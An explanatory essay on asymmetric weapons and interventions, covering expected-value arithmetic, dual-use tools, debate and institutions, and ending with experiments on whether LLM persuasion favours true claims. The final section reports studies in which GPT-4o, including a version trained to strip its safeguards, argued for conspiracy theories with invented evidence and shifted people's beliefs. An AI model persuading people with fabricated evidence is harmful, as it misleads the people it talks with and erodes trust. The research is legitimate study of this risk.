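# Asymmetric Weapons and Asymmetric Interventions

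## Two meanings of asymmetry

In writing about reasoning, philanthropy and dangerous technologies, "asymmetric" has two meanings. It can describe a tool that tends to favour the side with better evidence. A fair debate is asymmetric in this sense, but a fistfight is not, because it favours whoever punches harder. The word can also describe a project whose possible benefit is much larger than its possible loss. For example, a charity might pay for a trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps, which inactivate airborne germs, in a few dozen care homes. If the lamps don't work, the charity loses the price of the lamps and some staff time. If they do, they could cut infections in buildings everywhere. Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* favours such lamps over a new vaccine for a known virus partly because they act on many kinds of pathogen.

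An *asymmetric weapon* is a tool or method that works better for people who are right, or who mean well, than for their opponents. A *symmetric weapon* works equally well for whoever uses it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander introduced the terms in 2017 in Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, where "weapon" covers documentaries and emotional appeals as well as fists. He restated the distinction in a 2019 essay, available in audio as Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, which says that a symmetric weapon "works just as well for the bad guys as for the good guys".

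Some people use the term more broadly. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, an entry in the wiki of a web forum about reasoning, defines it as a weapon inherently more powerful for one side of a conflict than the other. By that definition, a tank is an asymmetric weapon for whichever army can afford tanks. The entry also cites a warning from Davis Kingsley, a writer on the forum, that a method can favour the wrong side. The narrower sense, in which the advantage goes to the side that is right or means well, is the one that matters for deciding which tools are worth spreading.

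An *asymmetric intervention* is a project whose probability-weighted benefits far exceed its probability-weighted harms. Unlike Alexander's term, this phrase seems to have no particular originator or standard source, and it is used loosely. People often just speak of a large upside and a small downside instead. Neither meaning is related to "asymmetric warfare", the military term for a conflict between armies of very unequal strength.

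### Upside, downside and sign

Judging whether benefits "far exceed" harms requires a way to add up outcomes that may never happen. The usual method is *expected value*, the average of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a statement of method by a large philanthropic funder, explains it with two grants of $1 million. One grant would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, the expected values are equal, and the funder would regard the grants as equally promising.

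The riskier grant will probably fail, but failing is all it can do: in nine cases out of ten nobody is better off, and nobody is worse off either (apart from the lost million). A risk of failure and a risk of harm are different things, and expected value on its own runs them together. It helps to split it. Let X be the value of the outcome, positive if the action makes things better than they would otherwise have been and negative if it makes them worse. The *upside* U and the *downside* D are then

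U = E[max(X, 0)] and D = E[max(−X, 0)],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. In the upside every bad outcome counts as zero. In the downside every good outcome counts as zero, and the bad ones enter as positive amounts of harm. Any outcome X equals max(X, 0) − max(−X, 0), so the expected value is simply U − D. The *sign* of an action is whether that number is positive or negative.

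In an invented example, the lamp trial costs 1 unit and has a 5% chance of a net benefit of 1,000 units and a 95% chance of producing nothing, which would lose the 1 unit. U is then 50 and D is 0.95, so the expected value is 49.05 and the ratio U/D is about 53. Few other uses of the money look so lopsided. A programme to rebuild the ventilation of every school in a country might have a 60% chance of a net gain of 5,000 units and a 40% chance of a net loss of 4,000. Its U is 3,000 and its D is 1,600, so its ratio is below 2, but its expected value is 1,400, more than 28 times that of the trial.

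U/D is above 1 exactly when U − D is above zero, but the two measures can still rank projects in opposite orders. Multiplying every outcome of a project by ten makes its expected value ten times larger but leaves the ratio unchanged, because the ratio doesn't depend on the size of the gamble. Someone who can do only one of the two projects and cares about expected value should rebuild the ventilation. Someone with a fixed budget and a supply of equally good trials might do better with trials, since 29 of them would together be worth slightly more than the ventilation programme and would cost only 29 units. In practice, equally good trials tend to run out.

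Finance already has a version of U/D. *Gain, Loss, and Asset Pricing* (Bernardo and Ledoit, 2000) calls it the gain-loss ratio, and defines it as the expectation of an investment's positive excess payoffs divided by the expectation of its negative ones. Economists ordinarily assume that markets offer no arbitrage, which is a chance of gain with no chance of loss and so has an infinite ratio. Bernardo and Ledoit strengthen this assumption by also ruling out investments whose ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. By this reasoning, an estimated ratio of 53 for a traded asset is mostly a reason to check the estimate.

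Charitable projects differ because no traders compete the bargains away. Coefficient Giving thinks that ideas with strong evidence and obvious appeal are probably already funded, and that the best remaining ones often look odd or uncertain. This is a plausible reason why some projects with lopsided payoffs remain unfunded, but it doesn't make any particular estimate trustworthy. Coefficient Giving also suspects that its own models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic.

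The ratio also depends heavily on what counts as zero. In finance, "excess" payoffs are those beyond some reference return, and a donor's reference return is whatever else the money could have done. Suppose the charity could have spent its unit on something with a guaranteed benefit of 20. Compared with that alternative, the lamp trial has a 5% chance of being better by 980 and a 95% chance of being worse by 21. The upside falls only from 50 to 49, but the downside rises from 0.95 to 19.95, so the ratio falls from about 53 to about 2.5. The expected value falls by 20, to 29.05, and the trial is still the better choice. Someone who claims that a project has "almost no downside" may therefore have compared it only with doing nothing.

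The subtraction also needs a common unit. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that built a software model for comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk reduction, uses the effect on the sum of welfare across individuals. This assumes that a large gain to some can outweigh a loss to others, which not everyone accepts.

The hardest part of the downside to estimate is *tail risk*, a very large loss with a small probability. A more dangerous project could have the lamp trial's numbers with a tail risk added: a 5% chance of gaining 1,000, a 94.9% chance of losing 1, and a 0.1% chance of losing 60,000. The expected upside is still 50, but the expected downside is now about 61, of which 60 comes from the 0.1% case, so the project's expected value is negative.

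People would be slow to learn this from experience. Ho's *BernardoLedoitRatio* documents a software routine that calculates the gain-loss ratio from a series of past returns, dividing the average gain by the average loss. If someone ran the less innocent project a hundred times and fed the results into such a routine, the series would have a 90% chance of containing no disaster. In that case, the routine would typically report a ratio of around 50, when the true ratio is about 0.8.

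A funder can avoid the tail by picking projects that cap the loss in advance, as the small trial does, or by asking about the worst case directly. Coefficient Giving says that ideally it would assign a probability to every outcome, but that in practice it often considers how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded and how much damage it could do if badly misguided, and looks for projects whose worst case is "acceptable". This is cruder than calculating D but also stricter in one way, since a catastrophe with a tiny probability may add little to D and still be unacceptable. The funder's own example of damage, a badly run advocacy campaign that sets back the policy it was meant to promote, is fairly mild. *Counterproductive Altruism* considers the more troubling possibility that the distribution of altruistic projects has a heavy tail on the harmful side as well as on the beneficial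 side. Donors could then not assume that a well-meant project is worth zero at worst, or that the probability of harm shrinks very quickly as the harm grows.

### Tools with many users

A sponsor can stop a trial, but once a tool is released, its users may have different aims. A technology or finding is *dual use* if it can serve both protective and harmful ends. For example, research showing how a virus becomes more transmissible could help people design both vaccines and weapons. *Biosecurity*, an older page that Coefficient Giving published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, lists dual-use research alongside natural pandemics, bioterrorism and biological weapons as a possible source of unprecedented harm. Founders Pledge's grant guidelines include avoiding weaponizable technologies.

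Dual use is where the two meanings of asymmetry meet. Suppose that a share q of a tool's users each do good worth g, and that the rest, a share 1 − q, each do harm worth h. Releasing the tool is then worth, per user,

qg − (1 − q)h.

This is U − D again, where the gamble is giving the tool to a user picked at random. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose 95% of users each do 1 unit of good and the other 5% do harm. If each harmful user does 10 units of harm, the value of release is 0.95 − 0.50 = +0.45 per user. If each does 20 units, it is 0.95 − 1.00 = −0.05, so release does slightly more harm than good even though 95% of users do good with the tool.

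Release breaks even when h/g equals q/(1 − q). If 95% of users are good, release does more good than harm as long as each harmful user does less than 19 times as much harm as a good user does good. The limit rises to 99 times with 99% good users and 999 times with 99.9%. The harm someone could do with a spreadsheet or a bicycle is far below these limits. The harm from instructions on growing a dangerous pathogen may exceed them, because one user could do more harm than thousands of others could make up for.

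Dividing instead of subtracting gives

U/D = [q/(1 − q)] × [g/h].

The bracket with q describes who has the tool, and the bracket with g and h describes what the tool does for different users. Alexander's term refers to theIatter. For a symmetric weapon, g and h are equal, and release is worth g(2q − 1) per user, which is positive only if most users do good. For an asymmetric weapon, h is smaller than g. If h is a tenth of g, release has positive value as long as more than one user in eleven does good, so it can be worthwhile even if most users do harm.

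An asymmetric weapon is therefore often a good thing to release, but an intervention can be asymmetric without one. A careful distributor can push q close to 1 by giving a symmetric or even dangerous tool to a few well-chosen people. A method can also favour the truth and still be a poor project because it takes too many resources for what it achieves. Debate may be one such method. Slate Star Codex concedes that it is slow and works only on people who are willing to engage in good faith.

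This simple formula leaves out a good deal. The share q depends on what users do, whatever they intend, so a well-meaning user who causes an accident counts as harmful. It also depends on the tool. A better lockpick attracts burglars, so q may be lower for the improved version than for the old one. If harmful users already have something nearly as good, h should include only the harm that releasing the tool adds.

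Because h is an average, it also depends on rare, extreme harms. Suppose one harmful user in ten thousand causes a disaster of 200,000 units and the others do little harm. The average is then 20, the value at which release does net harm in the illustration. Yet about fifty of the first thousand users would be harmful, and the chance that none of them had caused the disaster would be above 99%, so the tool would look like a success for quite a while.

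### Asymmetry within one person's work

The distinction also applies to a single person who has some good plans and some bad ones. Someone signing as "Dan from CFAR" calls asymmetric versus symmetric tools one of the main frameworks he uses to think about rationality. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. As he sees it, a rationality technique differs from a productivity hack or a motivation trick because it helps a person get more done in the cases where getting more done is a good idea.

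To illustrate asymmetry of sign, suppose someone has two projects, worth +10 and −10, and does not know which is which. A technique that lets them do 50% more work on both changes the values to +15 and −15, so the total is still zero. A technique that adds 5 to the good project and leaves the bad one unchanged raises the total by 5. One that only helps them notice the bad project and drop it raises the total by 10.

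Motivation tricks can also be symmetric in another way. LessWrong's *Dark Arts* reports that some people reserve that name for techniques that instil true and false beliefs equally well, which makes them symmetric weapons. Its examples include productivity tools that seem irrational, such as deliberately changing one's ultimate goals. A student who convinces herself that her thesis is the most important thing in the world will probably write more of it, whether or not it is worth writing.

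Dan's test does not sort every technique neatly. In CFAR's public question session, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), staff mention two techniques that benefit the individual, goal factoring and "murphyjitsu". Goal factoring means listing what an activity is for and looking for better ways to achieve each of those aims. It passes Dan's test because it can easily lead someone to drop the activity. Murphyjitsu means imagining that a plan has failed, working out the most likely reason, and fixing the plan. This strengthens bad plans as well as good ones, unless the imagined failure is that the plan worked but should never have gone ahead.

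## Why argument might favour the side that is right

The idea that argument favours the truth is older than the term "asymmetric weapon". In the *Rhetoric* (about 350 BC), Aristotle held that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, so when judges decide wrongly, the fault lies with the speakers on the right side. He knew that a trained speaker can argue either side of any question, but he thought that the facts don't support both sides equally well. His rhetoric relied mainly on proof. He compared stirring up a judge's anger or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and he approved of courts that forbade irrelevant speaking.

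In *The Areopagitica*, Milton asked who "ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter". He was appealing to the English Parliament in 1644 to reconsider the press licensing it had introduced a year earlier (Solomon, *History Speaks*). Milton did not want every opinion to have this freedom, and Cambridge University Library describes the freedoms he advocated as "partial and restricted".

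John Stuart Mill was more sceptical. In *On Liberty* (1859) he dismissed as sentimentality the belief that truth has an inherent power that error lacks to withstand persecution. Mill thought the advantage of a true opinion is that people will keep rediscovering it, however often it is suppressed, until it reappears at a time when it can survive. This doesn't strictly contradict Milton, who was talking about free encounters rather than persecution. But Milton's claim is less useful if free encounters are rare, and it depends on what counts as one.

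### Five conditions for a debate

Scott Alexander's 2017 essay on Slate Star Codex is partly an attempt to say what counts. He was answering writers who had concluded, after the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump, that facts and logic don't persuade people. Alexander thought that hardly anyone had tried. He listed five minimum conditions for a debate that could be productive:

1. Two people with opposing views talk or write to each other, and each listens.
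2. Both have chosen to take part and hope to get something out of it.
3. They respect each other, treat the debate as a joint search for the truth, and accept that they may be the one who is wrong.
4. No audience is cheering them on to score points, and they can look up simple facts.
5. They agree on what they are debating and try to stick to it.

A newspaper column fails the first condition, and an argument under a Facebook post usually fails most of the others. Cognitive psychotherapy is the closest thing to a real debate that Alexander regularly sees. For example, a patient believes that everyone hates her, and her therapist doubts it. They agree that she will ask her boyfriend whether he hates her, after first predicting his answer. Very occasionally the patient is right, and the therapist helps her find better friends instead.

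Alexander's other evidence is the response to his essay against voting for Trump. Several Trump supporters commented that it had shifted their views a little, though not enough to change their vote. Two people leaning towards Hillary Clinton said the pro-Trump replies had nearly convinced them. This is some evidence that argument can shift people's views, but these people chose to read a long political essay and comment on it, and their comments don't show whether they moved towards the truth.

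Alexander expects debate to move towards the truth because, in ideal conditions, the side that is right can present stronger evidence, cite more experts and appeal to more compelling moral principles. He adds that logic, done properly, can only prove true things. This is too strong, since a valid argument from a false premise can have a false conclusion. Debaters also have to test each other's premises, which requires something like the conditions he describes.

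Suppose that 100 independent studies bear on a question, that each had a 60% chance of favouring the true answer, and that 60 of them do. If each side makes a film about its five best studies, a viewer of both films sees five studies for each answer and can't tell which answer has more support overall. If the two sides meet and each can ask about the studies that the other left out, they can consider all 100. Each study is 1.5 times as likely to favour the true answer as the false one, so a surplus of 20 studies multiplies the odds on the true answer by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

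### Winning by coincidence

Documentaries are one of Alexander's examples of a symmetric weapon. The journalist Tim Harford suggested that engaging films about science might counter the doubt that tobacco companies once spread about the dangers of smoking. Alexander replied that a health institute can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company paid for. He assumes that if both sides have good film-makers, the films will be equally convincing whatever the facts are. He also considers emotional rhetoric symmetric, since it worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler.

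Violence is harder to classify, because the better side may have more supporters and so a bigger army. Alexander accepts this but attributes any such advantage to earlier persuasion. Antifascists came to outnumber fascists because people had rejected fascism on its merits, through arguments as simple as "fascists kill people, killing people is wrong". Fighting tends to reduce the better side's advantage, because it favours whoever is more ruthless.

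He concludes that people who use only symmetric weapons can at best "win by coincidence". He expects them to win about half the time, but their wins would be coincidental even if they won every time. A side that always wins because it has more money, for example, isn't winning because it is right, and it would lose if its opponents had the money instead.

Alexander does not object to winning with symmetric weapons. He writes that if he came across Stalin and happened to have a gun, he would shoot, without worrying that Stalin might as easily have had the gun. He thinks people should use such weapons, if only because their opponents will. But he thinks better habits of debate can build a lasting advantage for the truth, which symmetric weapons don't.

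Alexander's oddest claim is that opponents will help make argument fairer. Each side in a disagreement believes that it is right, so each expects to gain from a fairer way of settling the question, whereas someone who expects to lose a fight has reason to prevent it. He illustrates this with a parable about a psychiatrist, Sally, whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. He is also a powerful politician, and might have her committed if she tried to force treatment on him. She proposes that they both take the medication, and he agrees because he believes it will cure her. The medication cures whichever of them is delusional, and half the time that is Sally.

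The last detail matters because Sally can't tell which of them has the delusion. She can recommend the bargain in good conscience only because its result depends on who is ill. The argument doesn't extend to people who know they are wrong. The politician is deluded but sincere, whereas a company that knows its product is deadly would expect to lose a fair inquiry and would refuse a similar bargain. Milton expected his opponents to avoid a fair fight in this way. In his account, the champion of truth offers his adversary the advantage of wind and sun, but the adversary skulks, lays ambushes and guards "a narrow bridge of licensing".

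### How a small edge adds up

Alexander thinks better debate is worthwhile, though slow, because even a small bias towards the truth makes a difference when everything else is random. He notes that convincing 2% of people would have reversed three of the four most recent US presidential elections.

The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose that the side that is right wins any single contest with probability p, and that there are n contests, where n is odd. If the contests are independent, the probability that this side wins most of them is

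P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k contests it wins. With p = 0.52, the side that is right has a 52% chance in a single contest. It has about a 55% chance of winning most of 11 contests, 66% for 101 contests and 90% for 1,001. For 10,001 contests the figure is above 99.99%.

In the case of 1,001, the side that is right wins about 520.5 times on average and needs 501. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is about 15.8 wins. That side loses overall only if its total falls at least 1.3 or so standard deviations below the average, which happens roughly one time in ten. The expected margin grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root of n, so luck gradually stops mattering as n increases.

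This result depends heavily on the contests being independent. If the 1,001 contests are conversations in 11 towns, with 91 in each, and everyone in a town has read the same newspaper article and reaches the same verdict, there are effectively only 11 contests. The probability of an overall win then drops from 90% to 55%.

Weaker connections between contests also reduce the advantage of the side that is right. Suppose a war or a scandal can shift the odds in every contest at once, so that p still averages 0.52 but varies from one period to another with a standard deviation of 0.05. The side that is right then wins most of 1,001 contests only about 65% of the time. Even with an unlimited number of contests, that probability rises only to about 66%, because the outcome depends on whether the shared influence has pushed p below one half.

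Alexander compares the mind to a delicate instrument on top of an erupting volcano, in a hurricane. He suggests that a thousand trustworthy people in different parts of the hurricane could average their readings so that the effects of the gusts cancel out. This works only if their errors are independent, and a thousand people who all rely on the same three sources have only three independent readings between them.

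The value of p matters even more. If p were 0.48, the same calculation would give the wrong side a 90% chance of winning most of 1,001 contests. Adding more contests makes the favoured side more likely to win the majority, whether or not it is right. The 0.52 is only an illustration, and whether real arguments favour true claims at all is a question for experiments.

### Institutions that reward accuracy

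Most arguments don't meet Alexander's five conditions, but some institutions give people a reason to be accurate without requiring them to be fair-minded. *Asymmetric institution*, a short page of notes on Issa Rice's wiki, extends the idea of an asymmetric weapon to any institution that gives influence selectively to people with some quality and limits how they can use it. Its examples include betting, science and charity evaluation. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for instance, gains influence by applying strict criteria, which also prevent it from recommending whichever charity it likes.

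Betting is the simplest of these. Someone who is right 52% of the time and bets a dollar at even odds on each of 1,001 questions can expect to finish about $40 ahead, at the expense of people who are right less often. But the penalty for error is only as large as the stake. A commentator who can sell thousands of books by predicting a crash will hardly miss a lost bet of $100. Issa Rice's wiki also points out that someone can build a good record and then start saying false things. If they keep betting, they will eventually be found out, but they can stop.

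Scientists gain status when other people can replicate their findings, which keeps most pet theories out. Researchers can get around this by searching for lucky results. In Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution*, the economist David Friedman recalls his father's argument that cheap computers made statistical results less reliable. When a regression, a standard method of estimating how one quantity depends on others, took hundreds of hours, nobody could run a hundred of them and publish the best, but now anyone can. If there is no real effect and each test has a 5% chance of showing one by luck, 100 independent tests have an over 99% chance of producing at least one false positive.

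Replication is a good check because a second team that runs only the published test, on new data, has at most a 5% chance of getting the same false result. The check fails if the second team also runs a hundred versions of the test and reports the one that agrees, or if journals don't publish failures to replicate.

Adversarial collaboration removes some of this freedom by making opponents design a study together. In Alexander's example, Nyhan and Reifler had reported a "backfire effect", in which correcting a false belief makes people hold it more firmly, and Porter and Wood had found the opposite. The four researchers then planned a larger study together, and each side had a say in the methods and checked the results. They found that corrections generally did not backfire, and all four publicised the result. Such a collaboration can work even when the two sides have a good deal of contempt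 for each other, but Alexander thinks it needs good faith. A participant who wants the question to stay open can prevent the study from being run by repeatedly objecting to its design.

Outsiders may also try to capture an institution. Alexander is impressed that a company like Exxon has no easy way to take over climatology, and he wonders whether universities resist capture partly because their system of academic status is so perverse and obscure that nobody knows how to manipulate it. If so, a sensible-looking reform that simplified the system might also make it easier to corrupt. He worries about this but says he doesn't know whether it is true.

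### Being right, being good and being loud

So far "the side that is right" has meant the side with the true belief, but Alexander usually writes about "the good guys". These can be different people. A poisoner may know more about poisons than an honest but mistaken doctor, and a careful debate between them about doses would favour the poisoner.

Alexander would presumably reply that people can argue about aims as well as facts, and that the poisoner would lose the argument about whether to poison anyone. He counts compelling moral principles among the advantages of the good side, and his example about fascism has a moral premise. This reply works only if moral arguments favour good conclusions roughly as factual arguments favour true ones, and people who disagree about what is good will also disagree about whether that has happened. The narrower claim that debate favours true beliefs doesn't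 have this problem, but it gives less reason to expect the good side to win, because true beliefs help people achieve whatever aims they have.

Davis Kingsley raises a different objection in *Asymmetric Weapons Aren't Always on Your Side*, a June 2019 post that the LessWrong wiki cites. He warns that hardly any method of settling a dispute is neutral. Shouting matches favour loud people, television advertising favours rich people, long procedures favour people with free time, and rules against displays of emotion favour people who find it easy to stay calm. Each group has an incentive to push for the methods that favour it, and may do so without noticing. A rule that looks like a neutral standard of good debate may therefore favour one side for reasons that have nothing to do with truth.

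Kingsley also thinks that violence is worse than symmetric, because fascists are better at it than their opponents. One reader objected in the comments that the fascists had lost the most violent war in history. The answer was that they had fought much better than their resources would suggest, and that it had taken American industry and Soviet manpower to beat them. Another reader replied that a society needs productive cooperation to build factories and willing citizens to raise a large army, and that both have something to do with being a good society. The same side also argued that if violence really favoured bad people, thousands of years of conquest should have eliminated goodness.

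The best reply to this was that people can also cooperate to do wrong. Settlers cooperated to take land from Native Americans by force, and American industry depended partly on that land. The two camps may have been thinking of different kinds of violence. A street fight favours whoever is stronger and more willing to hurt people, while a long war favours whoever can organise the most people and equipment. A police force works because a very large coalition has agreed on who may use force and when. But empires have been large coalitions too, so the advantage of size is at best loosely connected to being right.

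### When more reasoning leads away from the truth

Kingsley's post was partly a response to Alexander's 2019 essay *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, in which Alexander asked whether reason, his main example of an asymmetric weapon, sometimes favours the wrong side. He supposes that people with unlimited intelligence, evidence and time would arrive at the truth. But along the way, additional effort could sometimes make their beliefs less accurate.

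His own views on the minimum wage went back and forth like this. At fifteen he thought it obviously helped the poor, because it gave them money. At twenty, after learning some economics, he thought it obviously hurt them by destroying jobs. At twenty-five he changed his mind again after reading studies that found no job losses. By thirty he knew of one review of 64 studies that found no harm and another of more than 100 that found a lot, and he was hopelessly confused.

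A curve of this shape can arise when the easy arguments mostly favour one answer and the hard ones mostly favour the other. Suppose 20 equally weighty arguments bear on a question. Three of the four easy ones support the false answer, and 12 of the 16 hard ones support the true one. Someone who learns only the easy arguments finds three to one for the false answer and does worse than someone who tosses a coin. If the hard arguments come in the same proportion throughout, learning four of them brings the count to four all. Someone who learns all 20 finds 13 to 7 for the truth. If nobody has yet got past the first eight, everyone who studies the question is either misled or undecided. Alexander calls such questions "epistemic traps".

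Debate can also go wrong when people have good reasons that they can't put into words. Alexander hates making phone calls. His parents used to ask him to justify this, and he couldn't, so he lost the argument, made the calls and was miserable. Some autistic people "stim", or make repetitive movements such as flapping their hands. A psychiatrist can easily get them to admit that they have no good reason for it, and they then avoid the psychiatrist. In both cases the person knows that complying feels awful but can't explain why. The fault is partly in how people conduct such arguments, since the parents' case looks much weaker if "I hate it" counts as evidence. Alexander observes that people often accept phrases like "it makes me happy" as evidence already, and that the trouble starts when very different people try to understand each other.

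His political example is a proposal to raise the salary of every member of Congress and cabinet secretary to $1 million a year, which he says would cost each person about $2 in tax. If this attracted people who made trillion-dollar decisions even 1% better, it would repay the cost hundreds of times over. He expects that on Twitter or daytime television someone would ask why he wanted to take money from starving single mothers to give to millionaires, and that he would lose the argument. According to an article he cites, only 9% of Americans think members of Congress should earn more, and another 17% would leave their pay as it is. He suspects that the current salaries survive partly because the subject rarely comes up.

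The pay example illustrates well how a format can favour the side with the shorter argument, but Alexander gives no evidence that higher pay would attract better people, so it's less clear that the shorter argument is wrong. He is sure that more debate, without more patience and care from the participants, can make public opinion less accurate.

His next example is Britain around 1900, where many leading intellectuals were socialists. He argues that the more economics and social science people knew, the more likely they were to favour socialism. Working conditions were terrible, central planning looked efficient, and the first good arguments against it, by the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, were about 25 years away. Yet Britain never became communist. Large parts of the working and middle classes opposed communism for the sake of king, country, God or tradition, and Alexander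 thinks they were right, even though the intellectuals had better arguments.

This example has several weaknesses. It moves from socialism, which covered many proposals, to communism, the most extreme of them. It also relies on hindsight. Some group will always have been right for poor reasons, and Alexander admits it is hard to tell whether the traditionalists were right by coincidence or because surviving traditions tend to contain useful knowledge. He also considers a rival explanation, that people did want a revolution but feared the rich would defeat and punish them.

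He recommends that people try to understand a tradition before dropping it, tolerate harmless behaviour that others can't explain, and test reforms on a small scale first. He also wants ideas to face less competition early on, because a good theory may start out at a disadvantage. The theory that the Earth orbits the Sun explained less than its rival for some time, and survived only because people tolerated it while astronomers worked on it. But he doesn't conclude that people should reason less. He points out that questioning tradition is itself a tradition that has been successful for 500 years, and he still thinks people should improve on traditions that seem obsolete.

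### Hoffman's reply

Alexander's 2019 essay grew out of his reading of *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book about how cultures accumulate knowledge that nobody fully understands. In one of the book's best-known stories, Indigenous South Americans processed manioc (also called cassava), a root that contains cyanide, in laborious ways that removed the poison. When the Portuguese took the plant to Africa, they left out these apparently pointless steps, and many Africans who relied on manioc developed chronic cyanide poisoning. In *Reason isn't magic*, Hoffman argues that people draw the wrong lesson from this story.

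He doubts that things got worse overall. The traditional method took a lot of labour, and nobody seems to have weighed the hours saved, or the famines avoided, against the illness. He also finds it unfair to compare perhaps a day's thought, by people who were just trying to get by, with hundreds of years of trial and error. People tell the story because the poisoning was so hard to trace, which makes it an especially hard case for reason. Even a perfect reasoner will sometimes make a change that was a good bet but turns out badly, and traditions don't meet a higher standard.

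The facts of the story are also in doubt. When Hoffman posted the piece on LessWrong as Benquo (2019), one reviewer cited a report of an outbreak in which people fell ill four to six hours after eating manioc. The outbreak shows that severe poisoning is easy to notice, but not that people could notice slow poisoning from small doses. Another reader, whose comment Alexander published on Slate Star Codex, guessed from an earlier conversation that a colleague from east-central Africa would dispute the book's account. The reader thought the colleague would probably say that everyone there knows the plant can make you sick, and that people keep it away from children and goats and eat it mainly when better crops fail.

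Hoffman doesn't mention Alexander's essay, but his point about selection applies to it. Alexander chose his cases because reasoning had led people away from the truth in them, so they show that this can happen but not how often. Suppose that debate favours the truth with probability 0.55 on nine questions out of ten, and with probability 0.25 on the tenth, which is a trap. The average is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.52, the same small edge as before. Debate would then be a good general policy, as Hoffman would expect. But on the trap question, more debates would make the wrong answer more certain to win, as Alexander fears, and the people debating it would have no obvious way to tell that it was a trap.

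### The cost of refutation

The salary example also points to a problem that can arise even when the question is easy. The retort about single mothers takes ten seconds to make and several minutes to answer properly. In the article Alexander was answering, Harford worried that true claims are often stale and dull, while people can easily make up new and more engaging false ones.

The effect can be large even if p is 1, meaning that the truth wins every contest that takes place. Suppose it takes ten minutes to make up a plausible false claim and two hours to check and refute it. In a 40-hour week, one person can produce 240 false claims and another can refute 20. The other 220, or about 92%, are never contested. Refuting all 240 would take twelve people working full time.

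Refuters do have some advantages. They can reuse an answer when someone repeats a claim, and an audience that has seen several of a speaker's claims refuted can start ignoring the rest. Alexander's fifth condition also helps, because a debater who has to stick to one subject can't escape by making a new claim every time an old one fails. Bets go further by making people risk money on the claims they invent. Someone who makes 240 false claims a week and must bet $100 on each stands to lose $24,000, if someone eventually establishes the answers.

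## Experiments on whether persuasion favours true claims

Alexander's case for debate depends on p, the probability that the correct side wins an argument. One reason p might exceed one half is a *truth advantage*, the extra persuasive effect a speaker has when arguing for a true claim rather than a false one. Measuring it requires equally skilled speakers on both sides, which is hard to arrange with people because they tend to argue better for what they know or believe. A large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will often argue for whichever side an experimenter assigns. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from people talking to LLMs.

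### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an LLM that argued against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The experiment was good evidence that facts can sway even committed believers. It could not show that true claims have an advantage, though, because the LLM argued only against the theories, and one arguing for them might have been just as persuasive.

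*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM persuasion both for and against conspiracy theories. Across four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 took part. An LLM was randomly assigned to argue for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"), and the participant then rated their belief again. In three of the four studies, the instructions allowed the LLM to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so bunking nearly always meant arguing for a false claim.

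Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further to remove nearly all safeguards. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points, and debunking lowered it by 12.1 points. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a one-point edge for debunking to a four-point edge for bunking, so any average advantage for truth was very small.

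The averages don't show that large shifts were more common with debunking and small shifts were more common with bunking. Debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for bunking. It seems that bunking convinced many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking convinced a smaller number to mostly abandon it. The scale may explain part of this difference, because participants started at about 55 on average, which left 55 points of room to move down and only 45 to move up.

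Participants also rated the arguments of the LLM that misled them as stronger than those of the debunking LLM (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They said it gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. Costello and colleagues suggest that one reason is that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunking LLM had to challenge their judgement, while the bunking LLM could affirm it.

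Study 2 repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o, whose safeguards made almost no difference. The model promoted the theory in 97% of bunking conversations. Belief rose by 11.9 points with bunking and fell by 12.9 points with debunking.

The bunking effect was easy to reverse. After giving their ratings, participants in the bunking group learned that the LLM might have misled them, and a second LLM rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in Study 1 and 15.4 in Study 2, ending a few points lower than before the experiment. Conditions for correction were ideal, because it came within minutes and the correcting LLM had the full transcript and the first LLM's instructions, neither of which is usually available to someone trying to correct a rumour.

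### An instruction to tell the truth

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues kept the standard GPT-4o but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but bunking raised belief by only 4.6 points. In the fact-check, 5.9% of the LLM's bunking claims were rated false, down from 22.8% in Study 2.

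The instruction reduced the average rise in belief from 11.9 to 4.6 points in two ways. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, the LLM did not really argue for the theory. It often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85%, it did argue for the theory, but raised belief only 64% as much as the standard model did. By a rough calculation, belief would have risen by about 7.8 points if the LLM had always argued for the theory. Weaker arguments therefore account for slightly more than half of the reduction, and the conversations in which the LLM did not really argue for the theory account for the rest.

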